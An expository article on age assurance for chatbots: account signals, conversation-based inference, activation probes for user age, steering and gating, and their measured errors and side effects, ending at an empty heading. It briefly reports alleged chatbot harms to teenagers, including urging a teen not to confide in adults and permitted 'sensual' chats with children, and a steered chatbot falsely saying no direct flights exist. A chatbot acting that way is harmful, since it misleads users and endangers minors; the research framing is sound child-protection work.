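# A Chatbot's Internal Estimate of a User's Age and External Age Checks as Ways to Protect Children

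## How can a chatbot find out that its user is a child?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The model works from the words of the conversation, which rarely include the user's age. Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age, or at least their age band. For a chatbot, it comes before every other child-protection measure, because the system can apply a rule for children only once it has some reason to treat the user as a child.

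In a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Much of this use is for homework and looking things up, but *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The survey did not cover children under 13.

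### Why chatbots came under pressure

The pressure came largely from lawsuits after teenage suicides. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The main defendant was Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions. In January 2026, the defendants, including Google, agreed to settle her case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Character.AI is now bankrupt, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble bringing in revenue (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

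Companies that make general-purpose assistants face similar claims. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* describes a suit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had urged their son not to talk to adults about what he was going through. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old. It expects the case to join a group of ChatGPT cases already before a San Francisco court. Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026) reported that the parents of a 13-year-old had sued Google. The parents say their daughter used Gemini on a Chromebook her school had issued, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. These are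 allegations, and the settled cases ended without a trial.

Sexual role-play is a separate concern. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta confirmed the document was authentic and says it removed those passages (Engadget, *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*). The following month the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, ordered companies to explain what they do to limit the harm companion chatbots may cause children and teenagers.

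Finding out that a user is a child does not by itself protect them, because the chatbot may still fail to act on that information. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, cite earlier studies in which sexualised exchanges with chatbots continued after the user had said they were a minor.

Two ages matter most, 13 and 18. In the United States, the FTC can act against services that collect personal data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* (2026). The equivalent age in the European Union is between 13 and 16, depending on the country. Eighteen is the usual minimum age for pornography and other adult material, and chatbot companies also use it in their own rules. OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, while Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18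 to use Claude. Below, "child" and "minor" both mean a person under 18 unless a narrower age range is given.

### Where an age can come from

Companies use "verification" and "prediction" in ways that overlap. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, an overview by Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), defines three methods, following the classification of an Australian government trial. Age verification establishes age from an authoritative record, such as a passport, or from an institution that already knows the person, such as a bank. Age estimation uses a bodily feature, most often the face and sometimes the voice. Age inference deduces a likely age from a person's behaviour, including what the person writes.

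The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask. A sign-up form asks the user to enter a date of birth or tick a box, and accepts whatever they enter. Lueks and colleagues do not count this self-declaration as age assurance, because it involves no technical means of identifying minors.

Account behaviour is a richer source of evidence about age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the stated age. In account-level age prediction, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) combines such signals to estimate whether the account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate applies to the account, which more than one person may use.

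A language model can also judge a user's age by reading the conversation, a method called conversation-based inference. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for services that have no account data or identity check. It takes in a dialogue of several turns and returns a label (minor or adult), a confidence score, and short quotations from the dialogue as evidence. A company can also use the text less formally. Heise online's *Youth protection* reports that Anthropic looks for "subtle signs" that a user is a minor.

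A company can also estimate a user's age from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer while it processes the conversation. Instead of asking a model to judge the user's age, the company runs a small separate program that takes these numbers and returns a probability for each age band. This internal age estimate requires access to the activations, so a firm that rents a model over the internet can usually use only the text.

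External age checks use evidence from outside the conversation and the account's behaviour. A user may photograph an identity card, log in through a bank or look into a camera, and the chatbot company needs to be told only whether the user is over 18. The check need not be repeated each time. Lueks and colleagues describe devices that store an age once and send it to services that need it, and digital credentials that let a user prove an age band later. An age band that an operating system or app store passes to an app is called an age signal. It is no more reliable than the step that produced it, which may be a parent typing in a birthday.

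Three of these sources are easy to confuse because all are forms of inference and may draw on the same chat. For example, a user might write, "can you make this shorter, Mr Daniels only lets us hand in one page and my mum takes my phone at nine". The teacher's rule and the parent's rule together suggest a schoolchild, although the message doesn't state an age. An account-level classifier might detect only that the account is active on weekday afternoons and inactive after nine. A model that judges the text could answer "probably a minor" and quote the words about the phone. A program that reads activations would produce, say, a high probability that the user is 13 to 17, without giving a reason.

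If the next message reads "that's what she sent me, I'm her tutor", the earlier cues describe the tutor's pupil rather than the user. Zhang and colleagues treat this as one of the main difficulties of the task. A system has to work out whether each cue applies to the current speaker, who may be quoting a child, talking about one or remembering their own schooldays. Cues also differ in strength. When Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to pick out Reddit posts probably written by teenagers, they had it treat a direct statement of age as strong evidence, references to school, parents and exams as supporting evidence, and slang or emotional tone as weak evidence.

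### Activations, probes, steering and gating

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, the list has 5,120 entries. Information about the user may be spread across the list in a regular way, though no single entry means "child". A linear probe can test for this. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes linear probes as simple classifiers trained on the features of a chosen layer while the model stays fixed.

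Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age on this model. They used artificial conversations in which a language model played users from four bands: under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64. For each band the probe learns one weight per entry in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

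p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is the squeezing function. The value p serves as the probability that the user is in that age band.

A probe that works shows that the activations carry information about age, but not that the model has anything like a picture of its user, since the activations come from the text and the text alone may reveal the user's age. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes this objection to the Chen probes, reporting that a classifier that used only the wording of the same conversations, with no language model involved, predicted age just as well. The objection may matter less for child protection than for theory, because a company that wants to know whether a user is 12 can use the information whether it comes from the activations or the text. The company should then ask whether a probe adds anything to a simpler classifier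 that reads only the text.

The two main ways to act on an age estimate are steering and gating. In steering, an engineer picks a direction v in the space of the model's activations, such as the one that separates adolescents from other users, and adds a multiple of it. The activations x become x + N·v, where N sets the strength of the change, and the model's answers should shift towards ones suited to an adolescent. Gating switches features or rules on or off when an age estimate crosses a threshold, without changing the activations. For example, the system may block romantic role-play, apply stricter rules to talk of self-harm, or close the account until the user passes an external check. Steering requires access to the activations, whereas gating can use an age from any source, including a date of birth on a form.

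### Missed children and misflagged adults

Any of these methods can miss a child, who is then treated as an adult and gets none of the protection. They can also misflag an adult as a child, and the adult then loses features or has to prove their age to get them back. When OpenAI announced plans to estimate ages and sometimes ask for identity documents, it acknowledged "a privacy compromise for adults" that it thought worthwhile, 404 Media reported.

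Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system acts. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them children. With a strict threshold, the classifier flags 70 children and 20 adults. If the company lowers the threshold to catch more children, the classifier flags 90 children and 120 adults. The number of missed children falls from 30 to 10, but six times as many adults are misflagged, and they make up more than half of the users in the child version. This happens because some adults write, behave or look like teenagers, and no threshold can separate people who have the same score.

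Researchers measure the two errors with recall, the share of actual minors whom the system flags, and precision, the share of flagged users who really are minors. Zhang and colleagues tested their system without the comparison cases and the information about time and setting that accompany each dialogue. Recall rose and precision fell, so the reduced system caught more minors and mislabelled more adults. Their final version, however, did better than their first on both measures, which suggests that better use of the evidence can reduce both errors at once. Their dialogues were synthetic, so it is unknown how large the gain would be on a real service.

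A designer must also decide how to treat a user when there is no evidence of age either way, which will be common in short conversations. In that case, Zhang and colleagues' system returns "adult", though they warn that this does not verify adulthood. This default misses a child who asks only a bare factual question. The opposite default, which British data-protection rules explicitly allow, treats everyone as a child until something shows otherwise and puts the burden on adults instead.

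The sources also become available at different times. A date of birth is available from the start. Account behaviour takes time to build up, and text and activations provide little evidence of age until the user has written something revealing. An external check can be strong evidence on the day but may miss a younger brother who uses the same phone a month later. Lueks and colleagues see an advantage in inference because it can run continuously and may detect when a child starts using an adult's account. They also report a suggestion from experts that inference should prompt a stricter check, not determine the user's age alone. Anthropic already does roughly this. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of a minor and reinstates them if the user passes a check by Yoti, an outside firm.

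This arrangement can spare most adults an identity check, but it protects only the children the first stage detects. How much protection a chatbot can offer therefore depends on what each source can establish alone, and on whether combining sources offsets their weaknesses or adds their errors together.

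## Does a language model hold an estimate of its user's age?

A language model computes activations every time it answers, so an age estimate inside them would require nothing extra from the user. Whether they contain one depends on what counts as an estimate. In the weaker sense, the activations need only carry traces of the words that reveal the user's age, which is all that a working probe shows. In the stronger sense, the model would combine very different clues, such as a teacher's rule, a bedtime or a remark about a pension, into a single quantity, and the same probe would work whichever clue the user gave. For age, published work supports only the weaker sense, and only in invented conversations. There is some evidence of the stronger sense for gender, race and social class. The difference matters most for a child whose messages look nothing like the text used to train the probe.

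### Training a probe for age

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's age but found no suitable public collection, so they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, write both sides of 4,000 conversations. They told the models what kind of user to invent and asked for a conversation that reflected that trait.

As a check on the results, GPT-4, a stronger model, guessed each invented user's age band and agreed with the intended label in 88% of cases. Confusion between children and adolescents accounted for 6.9% of the age conversations, and confusion between adults and older adults for another 3.9%. All other mix-ups, including those between adolescents and adults, made up only about 1%. Minors are therefore unusually easy to tell from adults in this data. A language model playing a 16-year-old writes a recognisable teenager, but a real 16-year-old asking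 for help with a spreadsheet may use the same words as a 30-year-old.

The reading itself took four steps:

1. After the user's last message, the researchers appended the beginning of a reply from the chatbot: "I think the age of this user is".
2. They ran the whole text through Llama-2-Chat-13B and recorded the activations at the last token of that sentence. They took these from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.
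3. They trained one logistic probe per age band to separate that band from the other three, using the formula given above. A penalty on large weights discouraged the probe from memorising individual conversations.
4. They repeated this for every layer, training on 80% of the conversations and testing on the other 800.

The best layer gave the right age band 98% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%.

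Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes, built for steering, at the end of the user's own message, without the appended sentence. These reached 96%, so the information was available at the point where the model starts its ordinary answer. This gives some reason to doubt that the appended sentence produced the earlier result by pushing the model to work out an age when it otherwise wouldn't have.

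The researchers also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a birthday party while a dashboard displayed the probes' estimates. After six turns, the estimates were correct 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

This study shows very little about how well the probe estimates age, and nothing about how well it recognises children, because no child took part. Eight participants were 18 to 24, nine were 25 to 34 and two were over 35. At least 17 of the 19 were in the 18 to 64 band, so a probe that always answered "adult" would have been right about nearly all of them. The 78% figure is not an accuracy for age.

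### What the wording alone gives away

The main challenge to the 98% figure is the objection about wording in *How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, October 2026). Garg's text-only classifier counted single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters, gave more weight to those that appear in few conversations, and added up the evidence for each age band. It also reached 98% (95% confidence interval 97% to 99%). It did equally well with only the user's turns, so the clues are in what the invented user writes and do not depend on the chatbot's replies.

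Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already achieves, here the counts of words and characters. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

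For example, earlier researchers trained probes to read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2, and the probe on the largest version scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A prediction from the spelling of the names alone scores 0.61, because names carry hints about country and region. The probe closes 0.30 of the 0.39 gap between that score and a perfect one, or 77%, so the model evidently adds information about location that spelling does not supply.

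For age, the headroom is about 0.02, or about 16 to 18 of the 800 conversations that Chen and colleagues held back for testing. The probe classifies about two more conversations correctly than the word counts do. The formula gives U = 0.11, but Garg advises against relying on it when the headroom is so small and instead compares the raw scores, which are the same to two decimal places. The second set of probes scores 96%, which is below the floor.

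A model can add knowledge to the text. It may have learned from its training data that "mocks" are practice exams for British teenagers, while a word counter can link the word to teenagers only if enough labelled examples contain it. Headroom, the gap between the floor and the ceiling, measures how much such knowledge could help. Role-played chats leave little headroom because their wording reveals nearly everything, which puts the floor close to the ceiling. A real chat about converting miles to kilometres also leaves none, since nothing in the text reveals the user's age and the ceiling is as low as the floor. Neither kind of chat can be used to test whether a probe does better than a word counter.

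Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that accuracy generally rises from the early layers to the later ones, which suggested to them that the probe was not just picking up the raw text. This argument is weaker than it looks, because accuracy would rise with depth even if the model only carried telltale words forward. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the appended sentence. Before the first layer, that token has the same numbers in every conversation, so information about the user has to reach it from earlier words, layer by layer.

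Garg also ran a test that bears more directly on real children, training the word-count classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and testing it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy was 88%, compared with 93% when the classifier was both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This may also help explain why a linear probe in the original study matched the intended labels more often than GPT-4 did. The probe could learn how each model plays a child from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4 had only the conversation it was judging.

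Real children write in yet another style, so a probe trained on language models playing children may lose more than these ten points, or fewer if the activations encode something that depends less on wording. Running the same transfer test on the probes would help show which and would take little work, but Garg ran it only on the word counts. If the probes stayed near 98% where the counts fell to 88%, that would be the first good evidence of an age estimate in the fuller sense.

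Some probes pass tests of this kind. Other researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using only statements that compared numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish-English translations. The probes scored 97%, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%, about chance. The phrasing of the number statements could not have helped with the translations, so the probes must have learned something more general.

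Garg concludes that the published scores do not establish whether the model represents its user's age. The conversations were a poor test of this because their writers were instructed to make the user's age visible.

### When users state their age, and when they do not

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, also object to the role-played data. They argue that the invented users reveal themselves mostly through stereotypes, so nobody can separate the model's inferences about a person from its associations with a hobby. They replaced the role-play with 14,000 conversations assembled from templates and tested three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The study covers age, gender, race and socio-economic status. Its age bands are under 11, 11 to 19, 20 to 64 and over 64, so the teenage band combines minors with adults aged 18 and 19.

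Each conversation opens with a greeting that either states the user's group ("I am a 16-year-old") or doesn't mention it. The user then asks for advice over six rounds, about food, drinks, hobbies or, in some versions, character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread or watching films, or stereotypical of some group, such as going to the mall for teenagers. The researchers trained their probes only on the greetings, using the same appended sentence as Chen and colleagues, and added "no information" as a possible answer, which the earlier probes lacked.

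When users stated their age, the probes at first identified it with perfect accuracy. The table shows the probes' results after six rounds of neutral conversation, and their output when the user had never given an age.

| Model | Stated age still read correctly | No age stated, probe answers "child" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.6% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.6% | 0.9% |

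When asked "What is my age?" after a neutral conversation, none of the three models named an age group. However, the age probes on Llama and Gemma drifted to "child" as the conversation went on, which Neplenbroek and colleagues call surprising. Their summary that the models are "mostly agnostic" about users who state nothing therefore fits the written answers but not these two probes. A company that switched on its rules for children whenever the Gemma probe returned "child" would treat every user in these neutral conversations as under 11.

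Gemma's results, which averaged 86.6%, also varied by age group. After six rounds, the probe still recognised all the children and older adults, but only about 70% of the adults and 76% of the teenagers. Nearly all of the errors were again "child". More than a quarter of adults who gave their age in the first line and then asked about bread were placed in that youngest band.

It is unclear whether this drift comes from the model or the probe. A linear probe has to return one of its answers even for activations unlike any in its training data, and these probes were trained only on greetings. A second measurement suggests that the probe is more likely at fault. In the same neutral conversations with Llama, the model's most probable age word after the appended sentence was a word for a teenager in 94% of cases, but the probe's answer was "child" in 90%. The two methods should agree more often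 if the model holds one settled estimate.

A small project described on the forum LessWrong, *do llms change their minds about their users and know it*, found a similar default without using a probe. It gave 600 of the role-played age conversations to a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and asked directly which age group the user belonged to. The model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the label. Probes on the same model reached up to 95% accuracy, but they also used the role-played data, so the objection about wording applies to them. Asking a model for its user's age and probing its activations can evidently give quite different results, at least in small models.

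Stereotypes affected the probes much less for age than for some other traits. When conversations were full of teenage hobbies and foods but gave no age, the probe classified the user as a teenager in 42% of conversations with Gemma, 20% with Llama and under 1% with OLMo. When conversations were full of stereotypically Asian items, the Gemma probe classified the user as Asian 99% of the time. The probes would therefore usually fail to identify teenagers who talk about typical teenage things without giving their age, though the Gemma and Llama probes would classify many of them as children.

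### Evidence from newer models

Chen and colleagues trained and tested their age probes on the same kind of text, so the probes could succeed on wording alone. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a fairer test by training probes on stated ages and testing them on hints about age. Their age probes did poorly, although the same design has worked well for other traits.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used probes on four newer models, the three largest being Magistral 24B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 14B. They covered gender, race and social class, each with two values, but not age. In their training conversations, users state their own traits directly and also mention someone else with different ones, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". This trains the probe to attach each trait to the right person, which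 an age probe also needs to do when a tutor quotes a pupil.

The researchers then tested the probes on users who gave only a name. Magistral's gender probe scored 0.989 on first names, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random name from one group above a random name from the other. The probes also picked up gender from occupations. The more women there are in an occupation according to American labour statistics, the more female the probe rated the user, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for Qwen3. A classifier that had learned only from phrases such as "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from a name or job title, so the connection must have come from the models' own training.

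A comparable representation of age is therefore plausible. Models have learned which exams people sit at 16, just as they have learned which names are common among women. But age is harder to estimate than an attribute with only two values. It is continuous, people's writing does not change sharply at the legally important boundary of 18, and most signs of a child (a school, a teacher, a bedtime) also appear in what parents and teachers write.

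Results from real conversations are weaker. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1. They tested it on PRISM, a collection of real chats by people who had also completed a survey about themselves. The decoder matched participants' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. Chen and colleagues had identified gender correctly 94% of the time on the role-played conversations. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the models and methods differ, but a drop this large is reason to be cautious about any score based on invented users.

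Choi and colleagues also distinguish the user's true trait from the trait reflected in the model's answers, since a reading of the activations could match either. They measured the second by asking Llama to write a mock encyclopedia entry about the user and noting the gender in the entry. The decoder matched that gender 73% of the time, more often than it matched the user's true gender. Chen and colleagues had seen something similar in their user study, where a man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed him as female. The probe's reading fit the chatbot's suggestions even though it was wrong about the man's gender.

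A probe that tracks the model's assumptions about age can explain why a child is getting answers meant for adults, and may show an engineer where to intervene. But it fails as a detector of children when the model has assumed the wrong age. How often this happens is an open question. The PRISM survey records age, but Choi and colleagues could not find a test request for age that did not itself push Llama towards one answer, so they tested only gender in this part of the study.

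Other researchers are replacing the linear probe with methods that need no labels. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes an encoder that is trained on ordinary web text and compresses activations into a small number of active concepts. If one of those concepts tracked the user's age, researchers could find it without collecting labelled chats with children, though they would still need such chats to check how often it is right.

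### An experiment on real conversations

To answer this question, researchers would have to record real conversations with children and adults who agree to take part, get a parent's consent for each child, and take ages from a reliable record. PRISM shows that it is feasible to collect chats paired with facts about the people who wrote them. Everyone should get the same tasks, such as improving a paragraph or planning a party, because otherwise a classifier could appear to detect age when it is only distinguishing homework from tax returns. The adults should include parents, teachers and tutors. Each person's conversations must all go in either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier cannot score well by recognising someone's habits.

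The test conversations should not state the user's age, but they must still contain hints of it, since no model can infer what the text does not contain. Researchers could use the design that worked for gender. They would train the probe on conversations in which users state their age, then test it on conversations from which they have removed ages, birthdays and school years but kept indirect hints, such as a mention of a curfew. A word counter that has learned "I'm 14" would gain little from that when classifying a conversation that mentions a curfew. If the model holds a general estimate of age, the probe should still be able to predict the user's age.

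The probe should be compared with two baselines that use only the text. The first uses word and character counts and sets the minimum score the probe should beat. It will probably score far below 98%. In *Aged to Perfection* (2025), a study of conversational English speech, the best text classifier for age reached about 73%, and measures of vocabulary alone did little better than chance. The second baseline, which matters more to a company, is a language model that estimates the user's age directly from the conversation.

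The sample would have to be fairly large. At an accuracy of around 75%, a test on 800 independent conversations has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so small differences between the probe and the baselines could be due to chance. The researchers should also report results separately for users just under and just over 13 and 18, and count how often the probe assigns an age band when the conversation contains no hint of age. That count would show the drift towards "child" in Gemma and Llama.

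If the probe clearly beat the word counts on the indirect hints, the model would hold an estimate of age in the fuller sense. If the probe also beat the language model that reads the text, a company would have a practical reason to use it. If it only tied with the word counts, the company could use the counts instead, since they cost less.

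## Does acting on the estimate make answers safer for a child?

After estimating a user's age, a company still has to change what the chatbot writes. It can steer the model's activations, switch on rules for children, or state the age in the model's instructions. Steering reliably changes answers, but the published experiments did not test whether it makes them safer for a child. The evidence for stating the age is better. Doing so helps greatly when a request is plainly risky for a minor, such as asking about buying alcohol, but much less when the request looks harmless, such as asking for a film.

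### Steering towards a younger user

Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat-13B with their second set of probes, which they call control probes. They wrote 30 questions whose best answers depend on age, such as "How can I stay mentally sharp?", and changed the answers in four steps:

1. They took the weights θ of the control probe for one age band as the steering direction.
2. While the model processed the question, they replaced the activations x at the last token with x + Nθ, where N = 8.
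3. They made this change at every layer from the 20th to the 29th. They had picked the layers and the strength by trying them on a few other questions.
4. They repeated the change until the answer was complete.

For each question, Chen and colleagues produced one answer steered towards an adolescent and one steered towards an older adult. GPT-4 then picked which of the two was "more targeted to" one of those groups. It was right for all 30 pairs, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. When the answers were steered with the first set of probes, which were slightly better at detecting age, it was right for only 27. Chen and colleagues suggest that those probes push the activations to values the model does not normally produce. The best direction for detecting age may therefore not be the best one for changing answers.

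The result shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the answers became safer, because the judge was asked only whom they suited. To a question about outdoor activities, the answer for an adolescent used emoji and suggested rock climbing to "get your adrenaline pumping", while the answer for an older adult suggested bird watching and croquet. Both suit their audience, and the adolescent's is if anything riskier, though it recommends proper gear. None of the 30 questions was about anything a chatbot should keep from a minor, and several were about retirement or managing medication.

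The comparison was also easy, because answers for a 15-year-old and a 70-year-old differ in many ways. A child-protection system has the harder task of treating a 15-year-old differently from a 25-year-old. The test did not include steering towards a child under 13.

### What else steering changes

Chen and colleagues saw unwanted effects when they steered other attributes. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After they steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A participant in their user study made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Users could not tell from either answer that the chatbot had withheld something. If steering it to treat the user as a child had a similar effect, a teenager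 who asked where to get help might receive a shorter or false answer and have no way to notice.

Such effects are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards behaviours such as concision or thoroughness, and had another model score every answer on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The steering direction's similarity to the model's direction for refusing requests, which is often used to predict safety problems, did not predict the measured effect on refusals. A company that steers by age would therefore have to test the steered model's safety directly. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a possible fix, which is to identify the part of a steering direction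 that weakens safety and remove it before use.

An engineer could also steer the model directly towards a protective behaviour, such as refusal. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models towards refusing unsafe requests and succeeded about 95% of the time. The engineer would use the age estimate only to decide when to apply the refusal direction, which would not have to include everything the model associates with teenagers. But refusal is often the wrong response to a child in distress.

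### Removing the influence of age cues

The opposite operation is to stop age cues from affecting the answer. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with indirect cues to the user's identity and one without. A child's conversation might mention playground games. Every conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations in the neutral conversation from its activations in the one with cues, at the layers that mattered most for the answer, and measured the size of the difference.

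The larger this difference, the more the recommended films tended to change. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama 3 8B. Correlations with the change in the films' plots ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 across five models for cues suggesting a child, but were much weaker for cues suggesting an adolescent, at 0.19 in Llama, 0.07 in Phi-4 and 0.03 in Qwen3 14B. The weak result for adolescents is a serious gap for child protection because the users in the lawsuits against chatbot companies were mostly teenagers.

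When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age, the films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. An age adjustment tuned on users who reveal no other traits may therefore be too strong or too weak for users who do.

To remove a cue's influence, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences into a direction v of length 1 and subtracted the part of the activations h that lies along it:

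h′ = h − α(v · h)v

At α = 1 this deletes that part exactly, and higher values overshoot. Setting α = 5 often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 points. In Qwen3 8B, films associated with race and films associated with age became rarer together, so the method did not always isolate one trait.

Nearly all of these tests used films, and they measured how much the recommendations changed, not whether they suited a child. Yan and colleagues warn that removing the age direction could stop a model from adapting its answers to protect users, as well as from stereotyping them. A company that removes demographic cues from its model to treat users equally could therefore weaken the model's protections for children.

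### Gating as an algorithm

Gating needs more than a threshold, because age estimates jump about from one message to the next. Three participants in the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues noticed the chatbot's picture of them changing often and losing what they had said at the start. A workable gate could run as follows:

1. **Score the message.** The probe or classifier returns a probability p that the user is a minor, or reports that the message contains no evidence.
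2. **Update a running estimate.** If there is evidence, the new estimate is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times p. If there is none, the estimate stays as it was.
3. **Wait for enough evidence.** The gate does nothing until it has seen several separate cues or one clear statement of age.
4. **Switch on.** The rules for children apply once the estimate passes 0.6.
5. **Switch back.** They stop applying only when the estimate falls below 0.3 or the user passes an external age check.

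The numbers are illustrative, and the right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.10 and four messages score 0.85, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90. The estimate rises to 0.33, 0.47, 0.60 (just under the threshold) and 0.69, so the gate switches on at the fourth message. Until then, the child gets answers meant for adults. Therefore, emergency rules, such as those for responding to talk of suicide, have to apply to everyone from the first message.

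The "no evidence" option matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the child now asks four questions about converting miles to kilometres. If each counted as a score of 0.10, the estimate would fall from 0.69 to 0.24 and the protections would switch off, although nothing had suggested an adult. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that two of their probes drifted towards "child", which would cause the opposite error of switching the protections on for an adult.

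Averaging also handles corrections badly. If the fifth message is "I'm her tutor" and scores 0.05, the estimate falls only to 0.50, so the tutor stays under the child rules. The system should instead reread the whole conversation whenever a message changes what the earlier ones meant. A language model that judges the text can do this directly, but a probe can do it only if the activations at the latest message reflect the correction.

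An estimate between 0.3 and 0.6 leaves the user's age uncertain. The system could then keep the current rules, ask for an external check, or limit only the features most dangerous for a minor. The last option seems best for a general assistant, since the user can still get help with a spreadsheet while romantic role-play stays off.

### A hard switch or a gradual change

A hard switch gives users with estimates of 0.59 and 0.61 quite different chatbots, but the switch is easy to test and explain because there are only two versions. In a graded system the adjustment grows with the estimate, for example by steering with x + pNθ, so that a probability of 0.5 gives half the usual shift. Steering can work by degrees. When Chen and colleagues steered more strongly towards a wealthy user, the model recommended steadily more expensive cars and flats.

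Grading the steering strength helps with some behaviours but not others. The method of Hsu and colleagues recalculates the strength from the activations at each token. Averaged over four models, it raised success at step-by-step reasoning from 42% to 76%, but for safety refusals it did about as well as a fixed strength (94.5% against 95%). They also tested an earlier method that scales steering by a probe's output, much as a graded age system would, and it did about as well as a fixed strength or worse.

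These results concern tasks rather than ages, but they fit what one would want for children. Vocabulary and length of explanation can change gradually, but a ban on sexual role-play has to be either fully on or fully off, because a partial ban would not protect a child.

*SaplingGuard* (2026), by Tan, Liu and colleagues, uses graded information about the user in a text-based system. One language model reads the conversation and keeps a profile of the user, including age, school level, family situation and current mood. It gives each lasting trait a value and a confidence score, and replaces the value only when a new one has higher confidence. If there is no evidence for a trait, it leaves the value as "unknown". A second model uses the profile to judge which of 36 written risks apply. If any do, a third model rewrites the user's request while keeping its legitimate purpose, and adds guidance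 for the chatbot that will answer.

The replacement rule keeps the record of a stable trait from changing back and forth, but it can also preserve an early mistake. If the system has confidently recorded a tutor as 14, it will correct the record only if it has even higher confidence in a later estimate.

Tan and colleagues tested the system on 276 three-turn dialogues about risks such as academic pressure and body image. The share of harmful responses fell from 17.1% to 5.3% on average across nine chatbots. Most of this reduction did not depend on the profile. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share fell from 18.4% to 5.3% with the full system and to 6.6% without the profile. Removing the model that judges risk had a larger effect, leaving the share at 9.4%.

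Age may still matter, because many of the risks were written with adolescents in mind, so even the version without a profile was built for them. The system also started with an adolescent's profile, so it did not have to identify the user as an adolescent. The tests did not measure how often it would rewrite an adult's reasonable request.

### When the model is told that the user is a child

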